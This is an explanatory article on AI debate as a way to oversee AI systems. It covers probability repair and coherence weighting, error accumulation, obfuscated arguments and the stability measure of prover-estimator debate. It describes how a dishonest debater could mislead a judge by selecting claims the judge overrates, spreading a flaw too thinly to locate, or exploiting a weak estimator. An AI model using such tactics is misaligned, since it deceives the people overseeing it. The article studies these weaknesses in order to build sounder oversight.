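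The theorem already predicts an improvement in the quadratic score, so the more informative questions are how large it is and whether other measures improve too. Predd and colleagues tested their algorithm on five panels with 160 people in total. Each person gave probabilities for ten simple events and 24 compound ones, such as one event happening without another. The table shows the average quadratic penalty per event, for which someone who always says 50% scores 0.25:

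| Panel | People | Original | Each person repaired | Whole panel repaired together | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.245 | 0.286 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.188 | 0.203 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.191 | 0.196 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.220 | 0.234 |

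Repairing each person's answers cut the penalty by 9% to 19%. But on share prices and Houston property, the average person still did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. In four of the five panels, repairing everyone's answers together was only slightly better than averaging the answers to each question, so most of the panel's advantage came from having more people.

Predd and colleagues also measured how much higher people's probabilities were for true events than for false ones. Repairing each person's probabilities separately widened this gap in all five panels, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 on share prices. This is better evidence that repair recovers real knowledge, because the theorem doesn't guarantee a wider gap. In four of the panels, repairing everyone's probabilities together widened the gap no more than repairing each person's separately.

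Joint repair can handle people who answer different questions, as judges on separate branches of an argument tree would. Predd and colleagues give an example with three people who are each coherent. In terms of the shop example, the first gives A 0.75 and B 0.2, the second gives A 0.6 and "A and B" 0.4, and the third gives 0 to both B and "A and B". Averaging the available answers makes B 0.1 and "A and B" 0.2, which is impossible because "A and B" can't be more likely than B. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* addresses how to combine forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions.

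### Separating repair from averaging

The largest reported gain comes from a study of intelligence analysts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes how 50 British analysts judged a fictional case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew how large each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics were in each, and they estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Half of them had just learned a standard technique for comparing hypotheses and had to use it.

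The four probabilities should have summed to 100%. They averaged 177% among analysts who used the technique and 154% among the others. If someone gave 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2, the repair subtracted 0.05 from each. Mandel and colleagues then averaged the repaired answers across all 50 analysts. The combined procedure reduced the average error by 61%:

| | Average error | Share of original error removed |
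|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.23 | |
| After repair | 0.15 | 35% |
| After repair and averaging | 0.09 | A further 26% |

The 35% improvement has little to do with the analysts' expertise. When Mandel and colleagues generated random answers between 0 and 1, repair reduced their error by 36%, from 0.33 to 0.21. Four probabilities that sum to far more than 1 are mostly too high, so lowering them helps even if they were guesses. The correct probabilities were 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31, so someone who gave every tribe 0.25 would have had an average error of 0.135, which is lower than the typical analyst's error even after repair.

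Averaging also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, because it pulls them all towards 0.25. But as the groups grew, the analysts' averaged answers increasingly put the four tribes in the right order, an effect that random answers did not show. The analysts therefore had some collective knowledge that averaging revealed. Most of the reduction in error came from averaging the first three people's answers.

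Dividing each answer by the sum of the four is simpler than finding the nearest coherent set, and it would have reduced the error slightly more, to 0.13 instead of 0.15. Mandel and colleagues caution that one case with one set of correct answers isn't enough to show which method is best. Their correct answers also assume that the twelve characteristics are independent within each tribe, which the case description did not state.

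### Giving coherent judges more weight

The distance between a judge's answers and the nearest coherent set can also indicate how much to trust the judge. A common formula gives each judge a weight of e^(−βd), where d is that distance and β sets how much to penalise incoherence. With β = 5, the shop judge's distance of 0.115 gives a weight of 0.56, compared with 1 for a coherent judge. An analyst who gave 50% to each of the four tribes would have a distance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.08.

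*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on the 58 students who answered questions about topics such as the moon landing. Repairing the students' answers improved accuracy, and weighting by coherence improved it substantially further. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) earlier applied weights to nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. Repair with weights produced significantly more accurate combined estimates than repair without them.

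Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, used sets of questions in which only one probability was of interest and the others served only to measure coherence. An argument tree could work the same way, with a judge's answers to extra questions about subclaims used to decide how much weight to give their estimate of the root.

Collins and colleagues later compared several weighting formulas on the students' answers. Weighting cut the average error by up to 21.4% relative to giving everyone equal weight. It cut the error by up to 38.0% in data from 2,858 people who had calculated probabilities about the genes of two turtle species.

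They suggest that weighting works for different reasons in the two tasks. The turtle problem gave people all the information they needed, so anyone who applied the rules of probability correctly would be both coherent and right. In the quiz, coherence was a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon gives him 100%, Buzz Aldrin 0% and "one of the two" 100%, without thinking about probability. People who are guessing often contradict themselves, especially if the related questions are far apart.

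Weighting judges by coherence can do harm when the coherent judges are uninformed or wrong. A quiz player who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon is wrong but perfectly coherent. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to everything, which happened to be perfectly coherent, so the most severe weighting counted them as much as the best judges. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and for one version of the task the combined answer was therefore worse with 100 people than with 25. More severe weighting usually reduced the average error, but it also made the result more likely to be worse than a simple average.

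Mandel and colleagues found that once they had repaired the analysts' answers, weighting them by coherence was slightly less accurate than averaging them equally. They suggest that repair had already produced most of the gain, since the case contained all the relevant information and there was no outside knowledge that coherence could have indicated.

Collins and colleagues weighted each person by their coherence on the other questions, which is close to testing judges for coherence in advance and relying on the coherent ones. In the quiz, this helped only slightly, because knowledge of one topic is weak evidence of knowledge of another, and it helped mainly when related questions were far apart. It worked better on the turtle problem, where every question required the same skill. An advance test would therefore be a better measure of a judge's ability to combine probabilities than of whether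 the judge is right about a tax table.

None of the people in these experiments faced an opponent who chose the claims. Without such an opponent, people who lack the relevant knowledge tend to give incoherent probabilities, so coherence is a sign of knowledge. But a dishonest debater can give such a person a consistent false story. A judge who believes it might give the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85, which are coherent but mistaken. Repair would leave them unchanged, and weighting by coherence would give the judge full weight.

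## How small errors at many steps can support a false claim

Suppose a root claim depends on 30 independent subclaims all being true, and each has a 95% chance of being true. The probability that all 30 are true is 0.95^30, or about 0.21. A judge who gives each subclaim 97% gets 0.97^30, or about 0.40, so an error of two percentage points per step nearly doubles the combined probability.

The judge is unlikely to notice that error at any one step. Even with a record of how similar claims turned out, the judge would need several hundred such claims to tell a 95% success rate from a 97% one.

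### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes the errors easier to follow. The natural logarithm of 0.97 is about 0.021 higher than that of 0.95. Thirty such errors add up to about 0.625, which multiplies the product by e^0.625, or about 1.87, and raises it from 0.21 to 0.40.

If the errors are the same size but random and unrelated, with the judge equally likely to give about 93% or 97% at each step, many of them cancel. The variances of unrelated errors add, so the typical size of their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. For 30 steps, the typical total is 0.021 × √30, or about 0.114, which changes the product by only about 12%.

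| Needed steps, each 95% likely | True probability of all | Typical range with random errors | Judge says 97% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.0059 | 0.0048–0.0073 | 0.048 |

Errors of size s at n steps typically total s × √n if they are random and s × n if they all point the same way. A debater who wants to shift the result therefore doesn't need to influence every step. Pushing 10 of 100 steps by s in the same direction has as much effect as random errors at all 100 typically do, and with 10,000 steps, pushing 1% is enough.

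Errors can also be in the same direction without any manipulation, because people are often overconfident. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people who judged debates about short stories were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident in a verdict. If independent subclaims rated at 95% were also true 88% of the time, the probability that 30 of them were all true would be 0.02, not the 0.21 calculated from the ratings.

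A debater can create one-way errors even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose each step has ten versions, all 95% likely to be true, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.021 in log probability. A debater who can predict these errors will use the version that the judge overrates most. The judge then overrates the chosen versions by about 0.032 on average, and so gives a typical step 98.1% and the whole argument about 56%.

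Liu and colleagues used a simple form of this selection when they regenerated each rewritten debate until it swayed at least one AI judge. A debater in training would have far more attempts and would learn from the judge's actual decisions.

An honest opponent can point out that a step deserves a probability of 95% rather than 98%. But the opponent can contest only a few steps in a debate that follows one path through the tree, and the judge's probabilities for the rest stay unchanged.

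### A flaw that neither debater can locate

So far, the judge's probabilities have been wrong, but a long argument can support a false claim even when every probability is right, as in the ten-step example. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few of the many steps are flawed, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

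Their simplest illustration resembles the ten-step example but uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit composite number (a product of smaller numbers) that no publicly known method can factor in a practical time. The honest debater argues that the number is composite by citing the result of a quick test and a proof that the test is reliable.

The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so in a slightly adapted version of the example, the debater picks a number X below the square root and makes two claims:

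- No prime factor is smaller than X.
- No prime factor lies between X and the square root.

RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one to attack. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number by halving the range about 1,000 times, until only one candidate remained.

If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again. Splitting every range in two, ten times over, would produce 1,024 ranges, so an honest debater who guessed at each split would reach the false claim in about one of every 1,000 debates.

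The same thing can happen with counting. In the debate about prime numbers below a million, Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and colleagues describe a case in which the debaters know the correct total for a long range and can count short blocks exactly, but can only estimate the counts for ranges of intermediate length.

Suppose there are 1,024 blocks and Alice's total is 8 too high. She divides the excess between the halves, so each is about 4 too high, which may be too little for Bob's estimates to detect. If so, he has to pick a half at random. After three rounds, the part in dispute contains about one error, and Bob has an even chance of choosing the half without it in each later round. If eight blocks are each wrong by one, the probability that Bob reaches one of them after ten rounds is 8/1,024, or about 0.8%.

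The original theory of debate avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factor or the wrong block. For debaters with limited computing power, the problem removes the main advantage of recursion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains this with a two-level debate. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that humans can't judge, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that they can. Writing out everything takes a million steps. The debaters need to write only about 2,000 if the opponent can identify one bad step to expand, but otherwise they may have to expand all 1,000 and write out the full million.

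### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in debates between people. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

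The experimenters wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Early free-text debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. When the team later recruited judges online, many were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so it added a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

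The team changed the rules to deal with evasive answers, ambiguous wording and misleading implications, but found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these argument trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without examining every node.

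For example, Barnes argued both sides of an earlier debate about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. She was confident that the distances had to be equal without friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't point to the flaw.

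This evidence is limited because Barnes and Christiano give no win rate for obfuscated arguments and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debaters were also looking for ways to break the rules, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues' statement that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work may understate the effort involved. But a system trained to win debates would also search for any strategy that wins.

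### Why an honest argument can look the same

A judge can't reject arguments as obfuscated just because they are long and depend on every step, since honest arguments can be like this too. The honest trees that Barnes and Christiano partly expanded already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in.

The debaters can disagree completely about the root claim while almost agreeing about every leaf, because small differences multiply across steps. The largest gap at a leaf was about 100% against 96%, but 30 independent steps at 96% multiply to 0.29, and 60 multiply to 0.09. Most disagreements were presumably smaller, but even 60 steps at 99% give only 0.55. This is why judges often needed 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

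In both kinds of debate, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is very unlikely to contain a flaw and the other says probably contains one somewhere. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater can say that the proof of the primality test must contain a mistake, without saying where. The honest debater can say no more than that about the claim that no range contains a factor. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated.

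An obfuscated argument also differs from the debater's real reason for believing the conclusion, but this difference doesn't reliably identify one, because honest experts' arguments often differ from their real reasons too. A physicist may see the answer at once, using concepts and instincts built up over years, and then have to construct a much longer argument that a layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers for which they could not write such an argument in a reasonable time.

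The opponent's failure to find a flaw is useful evidence only if the opponent would probably have found one had it existed. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% probability that an argument is flawed. If the opponent would find an existing flaw 90% of the time, failing to find one lowers that probability to 9%. If the opponent would find it 1% of the time, the probability falls only to 49.7%. The honest debater may know only from experience that the steps are easy to check, and have no way to prove it to the judge.

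### How little a random check reveals

When nobody knows where to look, the judge can check leaves at random. One check finds a single false leaf among N with probability 1/N, and m different checks find it with probability m/N. The last column below assumes that the judge starts with even odds between a sound argument and one with a single false leaf:

| Leaves | One check finds the false leaf | 50 checks find it | Probability of a flaw if all 50 are sound |
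|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 48.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 49.9% |

A 95% chance of finding the flaw requires checking 95% of the leaves. Barnes and Christiano point out that being able to check that many would leave little need for a debate, because both sides could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human could check them.

Mistakes by the judge make random checks even less useful. Suppose there are 1,000 leaves and the judge assesses 1% of them wrongly. A single check then counts against a sound argument 1% of the time and against the flawed one about 1.1% of the time. With one check per debate, detecting that difference reliably would take well over 100,000 debates of each kind. A heavier penalty for a bad leaf doesn't help, because honest debaters would incur it almost as often.

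Without further assumptions, better rules can't remove the need to search for a flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers protocols that can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. If even the best available argument needs every step at every level, the number of answers that someone must obtain or predict to find a flaw grows in proportion to the number of leaves. A protocol could need fewer answers if it used known structure in the judgments, such as a pattern linking the answers to different questions.

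### Finding a different argument

An honest debater can still win with a better argument. In the pipe debate, the point about perpetual motion was short and fairly convincing. In the RSA example, an honest debater could persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is informative. Barnes and Christiano don't expect that particular case to cause trouble in practice.

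With a short counterargument, however, the judge has to decide which of two whole arguments is stronger, rather than rule on one narrow claim. Barnes and colleagues wanted to avoid this because they expected it to work less well in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

The honest debater could also start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This works if the judge can follow the reasons for suspicion. But an expert may be suspicious because similar problems become messy when approached this way, and that reason is hard to break into steps.

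Another option is to catch the opponent bluffing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the honest debater multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the opponent which range contains a factor of the product. If the copy says that none does, the honest debater can prove it wrong by revealing the primes.

This requires a test question that looks just like the real ones but whose answer the honest debater knows. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions (which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse), creating a question together with its answer is as hard as solving one. The copy could also reply that it doesn't know. The honest debater would then have to show that the test question and the disputed one are about equally hard, and according to the post's discussion, nobody has found a useful way to formalise this.

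More redundant evidence would also help, because a false conclusion would then have to depend on many errors instead of one. In an example from Li and colleagues, a conclusion holds if most papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 support the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random finds a mistake about a quarter of the time. If the debater says that only 50 papers support it, the conclusion could be false because of a single mistake, which a random check might find only one time in 50.

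The prover-estimator protocol lets the honest side assign a small doubt to every step, so it doesn't have to locate the flaw. But some true conclusions may have no short or redundant argument. Barnes and Christiano believe this is the case for many important decisions, and that supervising those decisions would require either a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws or some other reason to trust what a model has learned.

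### How common such arguments are

Obfuscated arguments may be rare outside mathematics. They require a conclusion that both debaters can easily recognise as false, and a way to spread the error so thinly that neither can find it. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter suggested that spreading the error may often be difficult, because a lie spread over many steps is likely to contradict itself. The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. For example, when the task is to find the best of many options, a debater can defend the best one found so far while suspecting that more work would reveal a better one. Giving the opponent more computing time would often settle such cases, but not factoring, where even a great deal of extra work may reveal nothing.

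Michael and colleagues provide the best evidence that the problem may be rare. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In 154 debates between humans, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who was equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer.

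Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. They classed only 4% of the debates that judges got wrong (about one debate) as confusing even for an attentive judge. More often, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46%) or the judge had overlooked a clear argument (38%).

The setting made obfuscation harder, though. A few quotations can often settle a question about a story, and debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average. Judges could also ask questions, which the physics judges could not do under the structured rules. Michael and colleagues say their dishonest debaters may also have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. They suggest watching for obfuscation in debates on harder questions, and letting judges express low confidence when an argument is too complex to assess. This would keep judges from endorsing false claims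 in such cases, though they might also fail to recognise some true ones.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. Liu and colleagues showed people debates with six turns, and Carro and colleagues used debates with three rounds, which leaves little room for an argument with dozens of steps. Both studies test whether people can judge a short debate, so they provide little evidence about errors spread over a large tree.

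Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AI systems to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long texts. The systems did not become more truthful. They either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and argue that small model size is not the only cause. But both debaters started from a model with about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and an ordinary reader could answer the questions. The results are stronger evidence about the difficulty of training such debaters than about how often capable ones would use obfuscated arguments.

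## Which arguments tolerate small errors

In the 30-step example, errors of two percentage points nearly doubled the root's probability because the root needed all 30 subclaims to be true. A root claim that can still be true when a few subclaims are false is less sensitive to such errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which they call stability, although a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

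### What ρ measures

Each subclaim is either true or false, so a perfectly informed estimator would give it a marginal probability of 1 or 0. Suppose an estimator's marginals are all within ε of those values. Under the July 2026 definition, an argument is ρ-stable if the answer for the parent claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε, regardless of how the errors depend on each other. A fixed procedure computes the parent's answer from the subclaims' answers, so ρ reflects subclaim doubt but not support doubt.

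A conjunction of q true subclaims has ρ = q. The conjunction's answer is wrong if any subclaim's answer is wrong, so small errors in the subclaims can add up. If a judge gives each subclaim a probability of 1 − ε, the conjunction's probability can be as low as 1 − qε.

Now suppose that m subclaims are true and the parent needs only t of them. The parent's answer goes wrong only if at least m − t + 1 of the true subclaims come out false, since that leaves t − 1. On average, at most mε of them come out false, so, as in the telephone survey example, the probability that m − t + 1 or more do so is at most mε / (m − t + 1). The errors can reach this limit if they always strike exactly m − t + 1 randomly chosen subclaims at once, or none. So:

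ρ = m / (m − t + 1)

| What the parent needs | True subclaims | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Any 1 of 10 | 10 | 1 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| A majority of 99 | 99 | 1.98 |
| A majority of 99 | 66 | 3.88 |
| A majority of 99 | 55 | 9.17 |
| A majority of 99 | 50 | 50 |

The margin of the vote affects ρ much more than the number of subclaims does. With 666 true subclaims out of 999, ρ is 3.99, and if two thirds of the subclaims remain true as their number grows, ρ approaches 4. If the vote passes by a single subclaim, every true subclaim is essential and ρ is as high as for a conjunction.

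ρ can't be lower than 1 if the subclaims affect the parent at all. Even when any one of ten subclaims is enough, all ten might come out false together with probability ε, and then the parent does too.

ρ also depends on which answer is right. If one subclaim in a conjunction of ten is false, the conjunction is false, and it comes out true only if that one subclaim does. Its ρ is therefore 1. This makes refuting a conjunction far more stable than defending one, but only for a debater who knows which subclaim is false. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater does.

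### Subclaims of unequal importance

The formula treats all the true subclaims alike. In the shop example, the root might instead need both of these:

- The tax table is up to date.
- At least three of five tests of the checkout code are sound.

Suppose all six subclaims are true. A wrong answer about the tax table, or wrong answers about any three tests, would make the root's answer wrong. Researchers in query complexity, which studies how many inputs a procedure has to read, call each of these sets a sensitive block because reversing every answer in it reverses the result. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) uses a linear program to define fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues show that ρ is the same quantity.

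The program gives each sensitive block a weight of zero or more and maximizes the total weight. The weights of the blocks that contain a given subclaim can sum to at most 1. A block's weight times ε is the probability that exactly the subclaims in that block are wrong. The constraint therefore keeps each subclaim's probability of error at or below ε, and the block probabilities sum to the parent's probability of error.

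In the example, the tax table forms a block by itself and can have a weight of 1. The five tests form ten sets of three, and each test belongs to six of those sets, so each set can have a weight of 1/6. The weights add up to 1 + 10/6, or about 2.67. If each subclaim has a doubt of 0.1, the root's answer is wrong with probability at most 0.27.

A second linear program, the dual, shows that no better weights exist. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes it as spreading the least possible weight over the inputs so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1. Here the tax table gets 1 and each test gets 1/3, which again totals 2.67. Any solution to the dual gives an upper limit on ρ, and any solution to the original program gives a lower limit. The two limits are equal here, so ρ is 2.67.

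An opponent can also use the dual weights to choose which subclaim to examine. Li and colleagues divide each weight by the total to get the probability of picking that subclaim, which is 3/8 for the tax table and 1/8 for each test. If a debater says all six subclaims are true but the root is false, either the tax table is out of date or at least three tests are unsound. In both cases, the opponent picks a false subclaim with probability at least 3/8, which equals 1/ρ. An opponent who picked among all six with equal probability would find an outdated tax table with probability only 1/6.

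In their protocol, the opponent can show that the argument's ρ exceeds an agreed limit instead of picking a subclaim. If the opponent does so, the debater who offered the argument loses. That debater therefore has to find an argument with some slack, such as one with 66 supporting papers instead of 50.

### Growth over several levels

If the marginals at the leaves are off by up to ε, their parents can be off by up to ρε, and a root d levels up by up to ρ^d × ε. When ρ differs between levels, the factors multiply. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, proved that fractional certificate complexity, which is the value of the dual program, at most multiplies in this way when one function feeds into another. They also showed that this bound is exact under fairly general conditions.

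The same product determines how hard a lie is to find. Suppose a tree has three levels and each claim rests on a majority of 99 subclaims, two thirds of them true. The tree has 970,299 leaves, but ρ is less than 4 at each level. An opponent who picks subclaims with the right probabilities therefore reaches a false leaf at least once in 4³ = 64 debates on average, and would expose a lie 99% of the time in about 300 debates.

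| Tree with three levels | Leaves | ρ^d | Largest leaf error that keeps the root's error below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, two thirds true | 970,299 | 64 | 0.08% |
| All 10 of 10 needed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% |

In the second tree, ρ^d equals the number of leaves, so debate saves no work over checking every leaf. The first tree is much easier to search, but its leaves still have to be more than 99.9% certain for this guarantee to hold. A lower ρ slows the growth of errors but doesn't stop it.

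Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can use human judgment only by asking for answers needs a number of answers that grows in proportion to ρ^d, where ρ comes from the best available way of splitting the claim. They conclude that theorists would have to drop the assumption that protocols can only ask for answers to make debate work for less stable problems.

### What the 2026 revision corrected

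The 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability using the probability its estimator gave each subclaim, conditional on the answers to earlier subclaims. An argument was stable if the parent claim's error stayed below ρε whenever all these conditional probabilities were within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier answers were. The definition required ρ to be below 1. The main theorem used ρ = 1/2, so errors had to shrink by at least half at each level.

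| | 2025 preprint | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities within ε of the truth | Every conditional probability | Every marginal probability |
| Possible values of ρ | Below 1 | 1 or more |
| Parent needs 3 of 5 true subclaims, ε = 0.1 | Error up to 0.009 | Error up to 0.167 |
| Parent needs all of 10 true subclaims, ε = 0.01 | Error up to 0.096 | Error up to 0.100 |

The two definitions give almost the same result for the conjunction, but their results for the five tests differ by a factor of about 20. Limiting every conditional probability also limits how often errors can coincide. If each test has a doubt of at most 0.1, regardless of whether the earlier ones are sound, the probability that any particular three are all unsound is at most 0.001.

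An estimator can violate that limit. Suppose all five tests are sound, but the estimator gives a 90% chance that they are all sound and a 10% chance that they are all unsound. Each marginal is 0.9, which is off by only 0.1. But conditional on the first test being unsound, the estimator gives each of the others a probability of 0 of being sound, which is as wrong as possible. The parent's probability is off by 0.1, twice the 0.05 that a ρ of 1/2 would allow.

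This argument is stable under the 2025 definition because that definition doesn't cover such an estimate. An honest prover who relied on the argument could face an estimator who was badly wrong about the parent but only slightly wrong about each subclaim. The main theorem required the definition to rule this out, and it didn't. The revised definition covers every joint distribution with accurate marginals, so an argument now has to withstand errors that coincide, but it no longer has to reduce them.

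### Buying stability with evidence

The 2025 preprint also describes a way to make unstable arguments stable. The debater supports each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote among them. This is based on a method that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

Suppose a claim needs ten subclaims to be true and a single piece of evidence for each is misleading 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten pieces is misleading is 0.65. With seven independent pieces of evidence per subclaim, the probability that four or more are misleading is 0.0027. The doubts about the ten subclaims then sum to 0.027, which is below the 0.05 that the 2025 theorem required.

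The method needs a lot of evidence because the debater has to repeat the vote at each level with fresh evidence. With seven pieces at each of three levels, every judgment in the original argument needs 7³, or 343, pieces of evidence. A debater might find 343 separate orders on which to test the checkout code, but is unlikely to find 343 independent reasons to think the tax authority has issued no new notice.

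The votes also work only if the evidence is independent, which formally means that each piece is very likely to be right whatever the other pieces show. The human's answers alone cannot establish this, so someone has to know how the evidence came about. Whether people can do so is an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask, for example, whether a judge could accurately say that three pieces of evidence are independent.

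Wrongly assuming that evidence is independent is also more dangerous than ordinary instability. An unstable argument can stop an honest prover from winning, but it doesn't help a dishonest one. If the pieces of evidence in a vote share a hidden flaw, the vote can give the wrong answer, and the debate then rewards a prover for defending that answer.

The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* calculates how little correlation between errors is enough to break the construction. Its worst-case formula uses only the error rate and this correlation. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.01, even a vote of unlimited size could be wrong about 0.6% of the time. Ten such votes could together produce a doubt of 0.056, which is over the 0.05 limit.

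Under the revised definition, voting no longer makes a conjunction tolerant of small errors, because all the evidence for one subclaim may fail together. A vote of seven true pieces of evidence has a ρ of 7/4. A conjunction of ten such votes has a ρ of 17.5, compared with 10 for the conjunction alone.

Redundancy still lowers ρ if it reduces the number of subclaims needed to establish the parent. If any five of ten true subclaims would be enough, ρ is 10/6, or about 1.67. If all ten are needed, ρ is 10. The lower figure holds even if the subclaims aren't independent, as long as the parent follows from any five of them, which the judge has to assess separately as support.

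### Proofs and other long conjunctions

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Beth Barnes objected that their definition of stability was very demanding. As she read it, a parent claim's error had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. That rules out every argument in which errors can accumulate, including conjunctions and proofs that need all their steps.

Her objection addressed the 2025 definition. The revision no longer excludes conjunctions outright, because ρ can now be 2, 10 or 1,000, but the practical difficulty remains. A proof that needs 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000 if the debater presents them all at once. If the debater arranges them in three levels, splitting each claim into ten, ρ is 10 but ρ^d is still 1,000.

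Barnes also pointed out that stability trades off against compactness, meaning how small the argument is. She thinks the important thing is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest. The product ρ^d measures this trade-off. It is 10 for a single level of ten steps that are all needed, and 64 for three levels of votes with a ρ of 4. Replacing the short conjunction with the votes would make every step more stable but the whole argument harder to check.

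Geoffrey Irving replied that there is a third requirement: the prover must know the right answers to the subclaims. Without it, stability would be easy to get. A debater could rewrite a computation as a polynomial over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), where each value can be checked against many others. This supplies plenty of independent evidence, but a prover who can't work out the values can't use it.

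For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose in their revised paper that subclaims be sent to a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof. A proof with thousands of steps then becomes one almost certain subclaim, so small errors don't accumulate across the steps. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater could submit a formal proof that the number is composite, and no formal proof that it is prime would pass. The lower bound of Li and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the checker can test steps without asking a human.

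The judge still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary words. A checker also helps little in the physics debates, where much of the difficulty was deciding which principles applied to a pipe or an iceberg. For such questions, the honest debater needs either a short argument or one that tolerates small errors.

### How common stable arguments are

Nobody has measured what share of true claims have stable arguments that an AI system could find. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have missed some, because they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought it was easy to find claims that lack compact, stable arguments. Her example, which she credits to Paul Christiano, is translation learned without any translated examples. A system might infer a sentence's meaning from faint patterns across an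 enormous amount of text, without being able to give a manageable list of reasons.

Barnes admired the technical work on prover-estimator debate but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI questioned this. He suggested that the result should be significant for people who had worried about safety, since obfuscation now threatened only the honest side's ability to win. Barnes answered that this had always been the problem, because a judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated also ignores many honest ones.

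She would prefer a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. Honest experts often would know this, even when their argument is long and unstable, as with the proof about the primality test. Such a protocol would let the judge trust some arguments that are fragile as measured by ρ.

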